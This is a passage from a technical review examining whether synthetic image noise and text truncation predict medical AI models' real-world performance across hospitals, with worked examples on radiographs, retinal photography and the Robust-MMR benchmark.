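Earlier reports may be missing because the patient is new or had previous scans at another hospital. In the MIMIC-CXR test set used for the MAIRA-2 experiments, 11.4% of cases had no previous study. A model there has to work without an earlier report at least that often, since a hospital can also fail to send a report that exists. The share would be higher in a walk-in clinic with many first-time patients.

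A nurse's notes can also have gaps even when care was given. If one patient's heart stops just after the nurse has treated another, the nurse will attend to the emergency and may record the treatment late or not at all. A model would be wrong to treat the gap as evidence of missed care.

Even the clean text in a test differs slightly from the text in clinical use, partly because some gaps exist only in research data. Before releasing records, hospitals remove names, dates and other identifying details. MIMIC-CXR replaces them with underscores, so a sentence may compare an effusion with an earlier image whose date is missing. A model in a hospital would receive the date. It would also receive spelling mistakes, copied paragraphs and local abbreviations, which research collections may contain in different amounts.

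### Faults that occur together

Most benchmarks apply one perturbation at a time, but real faults often occur together because they have a common cause. A frightened child may move, turn and breathe out during a single exposure. Poor light in a clinic can make a retinal photograph dark and may also make the camera focus badly.

Faults can do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. In the earlier example, motion blur turned a fracture line 50 grey levels darker than the bone into a band only 10 levels darker. That band is faint but unbroken if the image has no noise, and a sharp line would still be five times as strong as noise of 10 grey levels. When the image has both faults, the band is no stronger than the noise, and a reader could easily miss it. A model could pass separate tests for blur and noise and still fail on this image.

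Bedside radiographs combine several changes that testers rarely imitate. Staff bring a portable machine to patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department. The patient lies or half sits, often with tubes and wires on the chest, and the beam usually enters from the front instead of the back. This leaves the heart further from the detector, so its shadow is larger. If D is the distance from the X-ray source to the detector and d is the distance from the heart to the detector, then:

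Magnification = D / (D − d)

In the X-ray department, the detector might be 180 cm from the X-ray source and 8 cm from the heart, so a heart 13 cm wide casts a shadow 13.6 cm wide. At the bedside, where those distances might be 100 cm and 16 cm, the same heart casts a shadow 15.5 cm wide. A model might report an enlarged heart when only these distances have changed.

The patient's position also affects the image in the running case. When the woman sits or stands, fluid collects at the bottom of the chest and hides the lower edge of the lung. When she lies flat, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and may appear only as a faint haze over that whole side of the chest. Adding noise to the upright radiograph would not reproduce this change.

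### Damage that depends on the patient

In real data, image quality is often related to the patient's health, whereas a standard perturbation test adds the same noise to healthy and sick patients' images. In the Indian sample, Google's system classed 32.5% of photographs as ungradable among patients over 60, compared with 14.9% among younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy eyes and pupils that do not open fully may be responsible, but they did not have the images to check.

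Cataract, a clouding of the lens, is a likely cause. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* notes that it often makes retinal photographs ungradable. In Moga, 21 of the 50 ungradable eyes had a cataract. In the hand-held camera study, even the reference examination was impossible in 40 eyes, 37 of them because of advanced cataract. A better camera would help little in such eyes, and the patient needs to see an ophthalmologist anyway. According to the study of reader variability, about half of the patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease.

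In the German data, poor images appear to be related to retinopathy itself. IDx-DR gave no result for 130 of the 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy (41.5%) and 441 of the 1,403 with mild or no retinopathy (31.4%). These shares are calculated from the counts and sensitivities in the paper, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Age could explain part of it, since patients with retinopathy were older on average.

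This relationship can make a perturbation test too optimistic even if the noise is realistic. Suppose a hospital takes chest radiographs of 1,000 patients, 200 of them at the bedside. Eighty of the bedside patients have an effusion, and so do 80 of the other 800. A model misses 10% of effusions on good images and 40% on images of bedside quality. If a tester degrades a random fifth of the images to bedside quality, the model is expected to miss 160 × (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%), or about 26 effusions. In the hospital, half of the effusions are on bedside images, so the model misses 32 + 8 = 40.

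A model can also learn the relationship from its training data and treat the look of a bedside radiograph as a sign of disease. It would then be more likely to answer Yes when a tester degrades a healthy patient's image in the same way. This would count as a lack of robustness in the test, although relying on the look of the image may have improved the model's accuracy in the hospital where it was trained.

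The amount of text also depends on the patient. A long stay in intensive care produces a long record, so length can indicate serious illness. But an unconscious patient, or one who shares no language with the doctor, may have almost no recorded history. Cutting all notes by half removes or distorts the information that length gives about the patient.

### Bad images that never reach a model

Rejected radiographs do not normally enter the archives that researchers draw data from. If staff reject 9% of images, a test set from the archive contains few examples of the faults that caused those rejections. Many digital X-ray machines now record rejects automatically (Neep, 2023, *Making the most of X‐ray reject analysis in the digital age*), so hospitals can find out which faults their archives lack.

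Staff do not screen all images equally strictly. Jones and colleagues found that staff rejected only 3% of portable chest radiographs, compared with 9% of all radiographs. Bedside images are usually worse, so staff probably accept more faults in them, perhaps because moving a very ill patient again is risky. Staff may also accept a noisy image more readily than one with half a lung missing. If so, reject counts would understate the noise in the images that a model receives.

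Researchers often filter the data a second time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR and RetCAD after excluding 84 patients whose images IDx-DR had rejected, 21 more rejected by RetCAD and 2 rejected by the human graders, or 12.4% of the original patients in total. Among the remaining 758, IDx-DR detected 99.3% of those who needed a referral. A Brazilian study, *Advancing healthcare with artificial intelligence*, began with 5,308 people and analysed 4,590 after a quality check. Measuring accuracy on acceptable images, as such studies do, is a reasonable aim, but a clinic also has to deal with the people who were excluded.

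The images a model receives depend on where it is used in the workflow. A system that helps radiologists read stored scans gets images that staff have already approved. The Thai system got photographs straight from the camera, and its own quality check was the first filter. The strongest noise in a benchmark may therefore be realistic for a system like the Thai one, even if it is unrealistic for one that reads stored scans.

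### How well do artificial faults match real ones?

The table lists common perturbations with their closest real causes. The frequencies come from different places and count different things, so they are only a rough guide. A dash means none of the studies above measured how often the fault occurs.

| Artificial change | Real cause | How often | How faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise on a radiograph | Too few photons | Underexposure caused 36% of rejections in the Nigerian study; all exposure problems caused 10% in the count by Jones and colleagues | Poor, because real noise varies across the body |
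| Noise on a CT scan | Low dose | Every scan in a low-dose programme | Good if added before reconstruction, otherwise poor |
| Impulse noise | Faulty detector elements or damaged data | – | Poor, since scanners normally correct known faulty elements |
| Gaussian blur on a retinal photograph | Bad focus or a cataract | 3.5% to 31% ungradable when people judged, from all causes | Fair for focus, poor for a cataract, which also reduces contrast |
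| Motion blur | Movement during the exposure | A minor cause of rejects in Ghana | Fair for radiographs, poor for MRI |
| Brightness and contrast | Exposure or display settings | Exposure problems caused 10% to 60% of rejected radiographs | Good for display settings, poor for exposure, which also changes the noise |
| JPEG compression | Storage or sending by phone | Every photograph in the Madrid programme | Very good at the same quality setting |
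| Pixelation | Shrinking of the image | Whenever software shrinks it | Fair, but real software often smooths the result |
| Rotation, shifting and cropping | Bad positioning | Positioning caused 77% of rejects in the count by Jones and colleagues; errors of aim caused 86.5% in Ghana | Good for cut-off anatomy, poor for a turned patient |
| Glare, stripes and tilt | Photographing a screen or film | – | Fair |
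| Truncated text | A limit on field length | – | Exact if the tester uses the same limit |
| Missing indication or earlier report | An empty request, a new patient or a report held elsewhere | 11.4% of MIMIC-CXR test cases had no previous study | Good for missing text, but no help with wrong text |

Photographs of radiographs are one of the few cases in which researchers have compared artificial faults with real ones. Doctors in places without a radiologist may photograph a film or screen and send the picture through a messaging app. Anand and colleagues trained six networks on ordinary chest radiographs and tested them on real smartphone photographs of such images. The AUC fell by 10% to 14%. They then added artificial faults to the training images. Glare, stripes and tilt helped more on the real photographs than blur or changes in brightness and contrast did, so the artificial versions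 must share something with the real ones. Even combined with two other measures, this training improved the AUC by only about 3% to 5%, so much of the loss remained.

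## Does withstanding synthetic noise predict performance at another hospital?

A model that copes with noisy images may still do badly at another hospital, because most differences between hospitals have nothing to do with noise. The best direct evidence comes from everyday photographs, where resistance to noise barely predicted how well a model handled a newly collected set of images. Perturbations that imitate a known difference between two sites can be more useful.

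### Five ways in which hospitals differ

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) sort the differences between medical datasets into five kinds of shift. The table illustrates them with invented examples based on the question about a left pleural effusion.

| Shift | What differs | Example at a second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquisition | Scanner, settings, processing | The software sharpens edges more strongly |
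| Population | Age, sex, ethnicity | The patients are younger |
| Prevalence | Share of patients with the disease | Fewer patients have an effusion |
| Annotation | How people assign the labels | Radiologists record only effusions large enough to drain |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body | Patients come later, with larger effusions |

Adding noise imitates only part of acquisition shift. The second hospital's machine may well produce noisier images, but if its software also sharpens edges or brightens the lungs, a noise test doesn't imitate those changes.

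MRI scans can differ between hospitals in more than their noise levels. *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction* (Noordman, Yakar and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks that speed up scanning by reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. Some of these methods assume that the noise in the measurements follows a normal distribution, but real noise is more complex because it comes from several sources around the scanner. The networks can also add detail that isn't there, and radiologists found such false detail in the output of the top three methods in a 2020 reconstruction challenge. If a hospital uses such a network, a diagnostic model may have to interpret images with false detail, and adding noise to conventionally reconstructed images would not test how well it does so.

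### The same model with fewer sick patients

A shift in prevalence can make a model's positive answers much less trustworthy without changing a single pixel. If π is the share of patients with the disease, the share of positive answers that are right is:

π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

The table shows the result for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, where the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

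| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive answers | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive answers that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Share of negative answers that are right | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The model's accuracy is 90% at both hospitals, and its AUC may also stay the same. A noise test could not detect the problem. Even external validation would not detect it if the researchers reported only the AUC.

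A hospital can correct for this shift without retraining the model or collecting new images, provided it knows its own prevalence. If the model gives probabilities, the hospital converts each one to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

Here π₁ is the prevalence where the developers built the model and π₂ is the prevalence at the new hospital. A probability of 69% corresponds to odds of 2.25. A drop in prevalence from 20% to 2% multiplies the odds by 0.082, which gives 0.18, or a probability of about 16%.

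The correction assumes that patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals. That is doubtful if the second hospital runs a screening clinic, where disease is usually rarer and milder. The model's sensitivity may then fall as well, and multiplying the odds won't fix that.

### Different labels and hospital markers

A hospital's reporting habits can lower a model's score even when the images and the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model agrees with the first hospital's labels in 90% of cases, and radiologists at the second hospital would label 5% of the same cases the opposite way. If those cases are unrelated to the model's errors, its agreement with the second set of labels is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%, a four-point drop caused entirely by the difference in labeling. Text scores that compare a model's written reports with a hospital's own are just as sensitive to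 the hospital's wording.

A model can also learn to recognise the hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) reports that networks given only the image could identify which hospital system a radiograph came from. A model can use this to guess the diagnosis if pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another. The clues can include the metal letters that radiographers place beside the patient to mark left and right, since their design and position vary between hospitals.

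An invented example shows how well a model can score with such a shortcut. Two hospitals each supply 1,000 radiographs, and 400 from the first hospital and 50 from the second show an effusion. The model ignores the lungs and ranks every radiograph with the first hospital's marker above every radiograph with the second's. When a random radiograph with an effusion is paired with a random one without, the model has a 54% chance of ranking them correctly. In another 41% of pairs, both radiographs come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half correct. The AUC is therefore 0.54 + 0.41/2, or about 0.75.

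Moderate noise would leave a large metal letter easy to read, so this model would keep its AUC of 0.75 on noisy images and look very robust. At a third hospital, where every radiograph has the same marker, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

### Evidence from 204 models of everyday photographs

To find out whether one kind of robustness predicts another, researchers need to test many models on both. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet. They compared the effects of synthetic changes, such as noise and blur, with those of natural changes, represented by unaltered photographs from other collections.

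Accuracy complicates the comparison, because a better classifier usually does better on every test set. Among 78 standard models, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs gathered in the same way, almost perfectly (r² = 1.00). Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the original images

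They estimated the expected accuracy by fitting a line to the standard models' accuracies on the original and new images, after converting each accuracy a to log[a/(1 − a)]. If standard models that score 76% on the original images typically score 64% on the new ones, a model that scores 76% on the original images and 66% on the new ones has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

The researchers then calculated each model's effective robustness under every synthetic and natural change, and correlated the synthetic results with the natural ones across the models that were not standard. The table gives some of the correlations. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of objects in varied scenes. The last column uses the frame that each model performed worst on in a set of nearly identical neighbouring video frames.

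| Synthetic change | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Worst neighbouring frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 |

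A correlation of 0.25 means that average robustness to corruption accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. Robustness to Gaussian noise, probably the most common perturbation in medical tests, barely predicted robustness on either ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. It was a much better predictor of whether a model's answers held up across neighbouring video frames. The nearest medical equivalent would be two radiographs of the same patient taken moments apart, so a noise test may be a better measure of a model's consistency within one hospital than of its accuracy at another.

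The stronger correlations for brightness and blur are hard to use for prediction because they can depend heavily on how the testers save the images. Taori and colleagues tested two versions of many corruptions, one stored as image files and one computed in memory, and the table shows the stored versions. For brightness, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.56 when the images were stored and 0.34 when they were computed in memory. The correlation with ObjectNet was 0.48 when stored and 0.11 when computed in memory.

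Training a model to resist these corruptions did not reliably help with new photographs either. A ResNet-50 trained with changes in brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, close to the −0.36 of a matching network without that training. Another ResNet-50, trained with two methods that artificially alter images (DeepAugment and AugMix), scored 58.3% on corrupted images, against 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.7 points higher than the ordinary network's.

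The correlation may be weak partly because the models differed so little on ImageNetV2. Nearly all had an effective robustness between −1.4 and 2.1 points, and random measurement error obscures differences that small. If moving to another hospital caused larger differences between models, a synthetic test might predict them better. The study also covers only classifiers from 2020 or earlier that label everyday photographs, so it gives no correlation for medical vision-language models. Still, its results make it unreasonable to assume a strong correlation for those models without evidence.

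### Corrupted images and unfamiliar questions

Kahl and colleagues made a more limited comparison in medicine. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med 1.5 on the radiology questions in SLAKE using (IA)³, which trains a small set of multipliers inside the model. To create a realistic shift, they left some material out of the training data and tested the model on it. In one experiment, they trained the model on CT and MRI scans and tested it on questions about X-rays. In the other, they trained it on questions about features such as shape and colour and tested it on questions about organ size.

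For comparison, they corrupted the ordinary test images with blur, noise and changes in brightness. The table shows relative robustness for closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers, and open questions, which don't.

| Change | Closed questions | Open questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on CT and MRI: low corruption | 98% | 98% |
| Trained on CT and MRI: high corruption | 87% | 88% |
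| Trained on CT and MRI: X-rays instead | 75% | 79% |
| Trained without size questions: low corruption | 96% | 98% |
| Trained without size questions: high corruption | 87% | 92% |
| Trained without size questions: size questions instead | 61% | 97% |

Kahl and colleagues conclude that corruption does not capture the difficulty of realistic shifts. In the sharpest contrast, the model kept 96% of its performance under low corruption but only 61% on closed questions about size. Under high corruption, it kept 87%. On open questions about size, however, it did better than under high corruption. Kahl and colleagues attribute such differences to how closely the new questions resemble those in the training data.

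The 61% figure is also imprecise, because the test seems to include only about 17 closed questions about size. In single runs, various models scored 35%, 41%, 47%, 59% and 71% on these questions, and all of these scores are multiples of 1/17 after rounding. The fine-tuned model got 53% right, or about 9 of 17, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 74%.

Other results make it unlikely that the size questions were simply harder. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med scored 71% on the size questions and 54% on the ordinary closed questions. After fine-tuning, it scored 53% on the size questions and 87% on the ordinary ones. A version fine-tuned without images scored 55% on the size questions, so the images apparently didn't help the model answer them. There were too few size questions to be sure, but this would be a serious weakness, and blurring the images would not have exposed it.

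Switching from CT and MRI to X-rays is a much larger change than the usual difference between hospitals. A CT slice shows a cross-section of the body, while an X-ray shows the organs overlapping. The result therefore shows that a large acquisition shift can do more harm than strong blur, but not how much harm a different brand of X-ray machine would do.

In the study's most realistic shifts, the models did at least as well, on average, on patients unlike those they were trained on. Kahl and colleagues trained models to answer questions about chest X-rays of men and tested them on women, trained on white patients and tested on others, and trained on patients over 60 and tested on those under 40. With (IA)³, accuracy on closed questions rose from 58% for the older patients to 74% for the younger ones. The accuracy of a version trained without images fell from 60% to 34%, so the usual answers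 for older patients were often wrong for younger ones, and access to the images compensated for this. However, all the X-rays came from one hospital, and accuracy was low enough that Kahl and colleagues doubt whether the result would hold for better models.

The SLAKE experiment compares how much accuracy is lost to noise and to a change of hospital, but it doesn't test whether one loss predicts the other. If changing hospitals always reduced a model's accuracy by exactly three times as much as noise did, the loss from noise would be a perfect predictor even though it was smaller. Testing whether noise predicts performance at another hospital would require measuring both losses in many medical models, as Taori and colleagues did with photographs.

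### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

The Camelyon17 dataset makes it easy to study a real change of hospital because it contains tissue images from five hospitals. The task is to detect whether an image contains a tumour. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained image-only networks on data from four of the hospitals and tested them on data from the fifth.

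They compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training, PGD and TRADES, which also train the network on adversarially altered versions of its training images. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, but they are still a harder test than random noise of the same strength.

| Training | Accuracy, four known hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital | Accuracy under attack, known hospitals | Accuracy under attack, new hospital |
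| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 90.5% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

On unaltered images from the new hospital, the ordinary network was the most accurate of the three, although it had almost no resistance to attacks. The network most resistant to attacks was the least accurate. The differences are only 2 to 3 points, and results at the new hospital varied by about as much between training runs, so the order could change in a repeat. But there is no sign that the extra resistance improved accuracy at the new hospital.

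The table gives little support for the more positive view of Alhamoud and colleagues, who suggest that pixel changes may resemble the differences between hospitals. They emphasise that the adversarially trained networks kept a high accuracy at the new hospital, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points in the move with both PGD training and ordinary training, and by 3.1 points with TRADES, which started from a lower accuracy.

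Resistance to attack also fell at the new hospital, by 22 points with PGD training and 18 with TRADES. A developer who tested only on images like those used in training would have overestimated resistance at the new hospital. Much of it remained, though, so the training was still useful for withstanding attacks.

Even a mathematical guarantee against noise covers very little of what a new hospital might change. Alhamoud and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, in which software adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's answers. The combined answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than:

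R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.32. Brightening every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.01 gives a total change of about 3.9, which is twelve times the guaranteed limit.

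Across training runs, the Camelyon17 results also varied much more at the new hospital than at the known ones. With ordinary training, the standard deviation was 0.1 points at the four known hospitals and 2.5 points at the new one. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) described the same problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, after training several networks to detect diabetic retinopathy and changing only the random seed. The networks did about equally well in ordinary tests, but their performance differed on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data.

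A retrained model that scores the same as the earlier version on familiar images may not perform as well at another hospital. An external validation of the earlier version may therefore not apply to the new one, even if the developer used the same method and training data.

The loss may also be hard to predict from how different the new images look. In a separate experiment, Alhamoud and colleagues compared photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. By a standard measure of visual distance between image collections, the photographs were the furthest from the other three types, yet certified robustness carried over to them best. So even if a hospital's scans look similar to the training images, the model may not work there.

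### Perturbations that match the cause

Synthetic changes are more promising when they imitate a known difference between sites. Laboratories colour tissue before putting it under the microscope, usually with a blue-purple dye and a pink one, and the strength of each dye varies between laboratories. Software can estimate how much of each dye every pixel contains, multiply the two amounts by random factors and recombine them. The new image shows the same tissue in slightly different colours, much as it might look if another laboratory had dyed it.

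Developers can add such images to the training data, a method called targeted augmentation. Di Salvo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which this method worked better than generic changes and gave promising results on real shifts between tissue datasets.

Di Salvo and colleagues then used the tailored corruptions in MedMNIST-C for targeted augmentation when training a ResNet-18. Without augmentation, the model's AUC on corrupted images averaged 84.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training with the same corruptions that appeared in the test raised the average by 9.2 points.

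The gain shrank to 4.0 points when Di Salvo and colleagues tested the network only on groups of corruption left out of its training, for example by training without any kind of blur and testing on blur. RandAugment, a generic method that applies random changes such as altered contrast and sharpness, gained 3.9 points. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on training with similar corruption. They did not test the network at another hospital, but if training on noise and altered colours gives limited protection against blur, it probably wouldn't give much protection against a new scanner whose effects nobody has identified.

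Training on artificially altered images can still help with a natural shift that the alterations were not designed to copy. Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which had barely helped on ImageNetV2, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Perhaps both the altered training images and the artworks disturb fine texture but leave the overall shape recognisable. Because the benefit differed so much between the two collections, the training's value for a particular hospital has to be tested.

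### Testing the imitation against the real thing

Before using synthetic damage as a stand-in for real damage, researchers should check that models respond to both in the same way. They need images with real damage and reliable labels, and clean images they can degrade artificially to the same strength. They then run several models on both sets. If the models whose performance drops most on the artificially degraded images also drop most on the real ones, synthetic damage is a useful proxy. Testing a single model can show whether the two drops are similar in size, but not whether the synthetic test would rank models correctly.

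*Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* (Wang and Choi, 2026) compared simulated with real overexposure in photographs of strawberry plants. Wang and Choi trained image-only networks to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, with 2,000 photographs for each of three diseases. To imitate strong sunlight, they raised the brightness and contrast of every photograph and set all pixels at or above 235 to 255, the maximum. For real overexposure, they selected unaltered photographs that were taken between 11:00 and 14:00 and were in the top tenth for the share of pixels at maximum brightness, which gave them 62 to 72 photographs per disease.

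Networks trained on the original photographs did badly on the artificially overexposed ones but well on the real ones, so a developer who relied on the artificial test would have rejected networks that worked in sunlight.

The two sets probably differed in strength as well as in kind. The artificial version raised the average share of pixels at maximum brightness from 0.6–1.8% to 17–26%. If the average over all the original photographs was at most 1.8%, the average over the brightest tenth was at most 18%, and probably far lower. A milder artificial version might have matched the real photographs better.

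The same study shows how artificial damage can reveal the correct answer. In an earlier analysis, networks trained and tested on overexposed images often scored higher than those trained and tested on the originals, even though washing out part of a leaf should not make a disease easier to see. For one disease, the balanced accuracy of EfficientNetV2 was 88.2% with overexposure and 69.5% without.

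Wang and Choi traced this to how the photographs were collected. The healthy and diseased plants came from different greenhouses, which differed in brightness, so a fixed threshold of 235 washed out more of the image in one group than in the other. The amount of white therefore helped predict the label. A simple classifier using only overall measures of exposure reached a balanced accuracy of 81% to 92%.

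The same could happen with medical images. If bedside radiographs are brighter on average and more often show an effusion, a fixed increase in brightness will turn more of their pixels white, and a model could use the white areas to guess that an effusion is present. Testers can check for this by training a simple classifier on a few image statistics, such as mean brightness and the share of pixels at 255 (white), before and after the perturbation. If the classifier predicts the diagnosis better afterwards, the perturbation has added a clue.

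In the strawberry data, no greenhouse supplied both healthy and diseased plants, so real photographs alone would not have solved the problem. When Wang and Choi put each greenhouse's photographs in either the training data or the test data, but not both, balanced accuracy fell by up to 17 points. They treat these scores as a lower limit, because the split also disturbs the balance of the data. To avoid the same problem, medical researchers should look for real degraded images of both sick and healthy patients from each hospital.

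Retinal photography could be unusually well suited to testing how closely artificial degradation matches the real kind. The hand-held camera study described earlier provides two photographs of the same eye with the same disease, one taken before eye drops and one after. The first, taken through a narrower pupil, is often much worse. Researchers could darken and blur the better photograph until it matched the worse one in brightness and sharpness, then compare a model's answers to the two. A large difference would mean that the artificial version failed to reproduce an important effect of a narrow pupil.

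### When to trust a synthetic test

A synthetic test helps predict how a model will perform at a new hospital when the testers know what will differ there and can reproduce it well. Suppose a hospital wants to use a CT model, and its scans use half the radiation dose of those in the training data. The developers can simulate half-dose scans from the raw measurements of their own patients, a method that closely matched real low-dose scans in the pig study. If the model misses many more nodules on the simulated scans than on the originals, the hospital has good reason to expect it to miss more on its own scans too.

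A good result would deserve less weight. It would make the lower dose an unlikely cause of failure, but the model could still fail because the hospital has different patients, another reconstruction method or radiologists who define a nodule differently. If nobody knows how the new site differs, choosing which kinds of noise and blur to add is mostly guesswork, and a high average score gives little reason for confidence that the model will work there.

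Hospitals may prefer synthetic tests because local validation can take a long time. To estimate sensitivity, a hospital needs patients who have the disease. With 100 such patients, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. Finding 100 takes about 500 consecutive patients if 20% have the disease, and about 5,000 if 2% do.

The hospital can avoid most of this work by choosing cases from its archive, for example 100 patients with the disease and 100 without. It can then estimate sensitivity and specificity separately on its own images, and use the formula for prevalence to calculate how often a positive answer would be right in its ordinary patients. The patients with the disease should include a realistic share of subtle cases, because almost any model would look good on obvious effusions alone.

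## How should a test combining image noise and truncated text be designed?

A combined test should measure the effects of image noise and missing text separately as well as together, at levels that occur in the hospital where the model will be used. A published test of the Robust-MMR model did neither, which makes its results hard to interpret.

### Robust-MMR

Filvantorkaman and Piri designed Robust-MMR to cope with differences between scanners, hospitals and reporting styles. They pre-trained it on about 300,000 captioned medical images, hiding parts of each image and caption so that the model learned to fill them in. The method and the two image collections are the same as in *Multi-Modal Masked Autoencoders for Medical Vision-and-Language Pre-Training* by Chen, Du and colleagues (2022), who hid 75% of each image and 15% of each text.

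Filvantorkaman and Piri's main change was to damage the inputs as well, for example with noise, altered contrast, dropped sentences and truncated text. They call this robust masking. They also added two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

L = λ₁L_img + λ₂L_txt + λ₃L_dom + λ₄L_res

L_img and L_txt measure errors in the reconstructed image and text. L_dom (domain consistency) is high when the model represents similar cases from different sources differently. L_res (modality resilience) is high when the model represents the image or text alone differently from the two together. The weights λ set how much each of the four terms counts.

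They then fine-tuned the model on medical questions and tested it with "synthetic noise and partial text truncation". The table compares the model with three older ones.

| Model | VQA-RAD, clean | VQA-RAD, perturbed | Drop in points | SLAKE, perturbed | VQA-2019, perturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAN | 76.0% | 68.2% | 7.8 | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| MEVF | 77.0% | 69.4% | 7.6 | 66.8% | 68.1% |
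| CPRD | 78.2% | 71.0% | 7.2 | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| Robust-MMR | 80.4% | 75.6% | 4.8 | 73.9% | 76.8% |

In a second test, the models matched images with captions from ROCO, one of the two pre-training collections. The table shows R@10, which is how often the right match was among the top ten, before and after perturbation.

| Model | R@10, clean | R@10, perturbed | Drop in points | Increase in mean rank |
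| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViLT | 43.2% | 35.1% | 8.1 | 18.4 |
| METER | 45.1% | 36.8% | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Robust-MMR, without fine-tuning | 61.2% | 54.9% | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Robust-MMR, fine-tuned | 66.1% | 61.8% | 4.3 | 4.1 |

Robust-MMR lost the least here too, but an average change in rank can hide large individual changes. Among 2,000 captions, an average increase of 4.1 could mean that every caption fell about four places, or that 20 fell 410 places each.

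Filvantorkaman and Piri also added the parts of their method one at a time and measured accuracy on the perturbed VQA-RAD questions.

| Training | Accuracy, perturbed |
| --- | --- |
| Masked reconstruction only | 69.1% |
| With robust masking | 71.8% |
| With domain consistency as well | 73.9% |
| With modality resilience as well | 75.6% |

This comparison doesn't include scores on clean questions, so some of the 6.5-point gain may be a general improvement in accuracy. The similar model by Chen and colleagues scored 77.0% on clean VQA-RAD questions. If the plain version of Robust-MMR also scored 77.0%, the additions raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points, about half of their gain on perturbed questions.

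### Missing settings and doubtful clean scores

Nobody could repeat Filvantorkaman and Piri's test from their written description. They plot accuracy against the intensity of the perturbation, but the description omits the noise strength, the length of the text cuts, the number of random seeds and confidence intervals.

It is also unclear which text they cut. A VQA-RAD case consists of an image and a question, so truncating its text presumably means cutting the question, which can make it unanswerable, as in the running case. In the retrieval test, the text is the caption, so truncating it does a different kind of damage.

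The test does not score image noise and truncated text separately. Robust-MMR's 4.8-point drop could therefore come almost entirely from either one, and a hospital with noisy images but complete text could not tell which one caused it. Cui and colleagues scored each type of image damage separately and found that blur did more harm than faults specific to medical images, such as a badly chosen display window.

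The clean scores on VQA-RAD also differ within the Robust-MMR paper. Its table of results by dataset gives 83.3% for Robust-MMR, 79.1% for BAN, 81.1% for MEVF and 83.2% for CPRD. Measured from these scores, Robust-MMR would drop 7.7 points and the others 10.9 to 12.2. Robust-MMR would still lose the least, but its lead over CPRD on clean inputs would be only 0.1 points.

The perturbation test doesn't report scores on clean inputs for SLAKE and VQA-2019. Another table gives Robust-MMR 74.6% on SLAKE in what Filvantorkaman and Piri call cross-domain evaluation, and using that as the baseline would make the drop under perturbation only 0.7 points. The drop would be 9.4 points if the baseline were the 83.3% that Chen and colleagues' similar model scored on clean SLAKE questions. Neither estimate is reliable, because the models may have had different training.

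The older models' scores are far above those in earlier papers. The table compares their accuracy on clean VQA-RAD questions.

| Model | Chen and colleagues | Filvantorkaman and Piri, perturbation test | Filvantorkaman and Piri, other table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAN | 58.3% | 76.0% | 79.1% |
| MEVF | 66.1% | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| CPRD | 67.8% | 78.2% | 83.2% |

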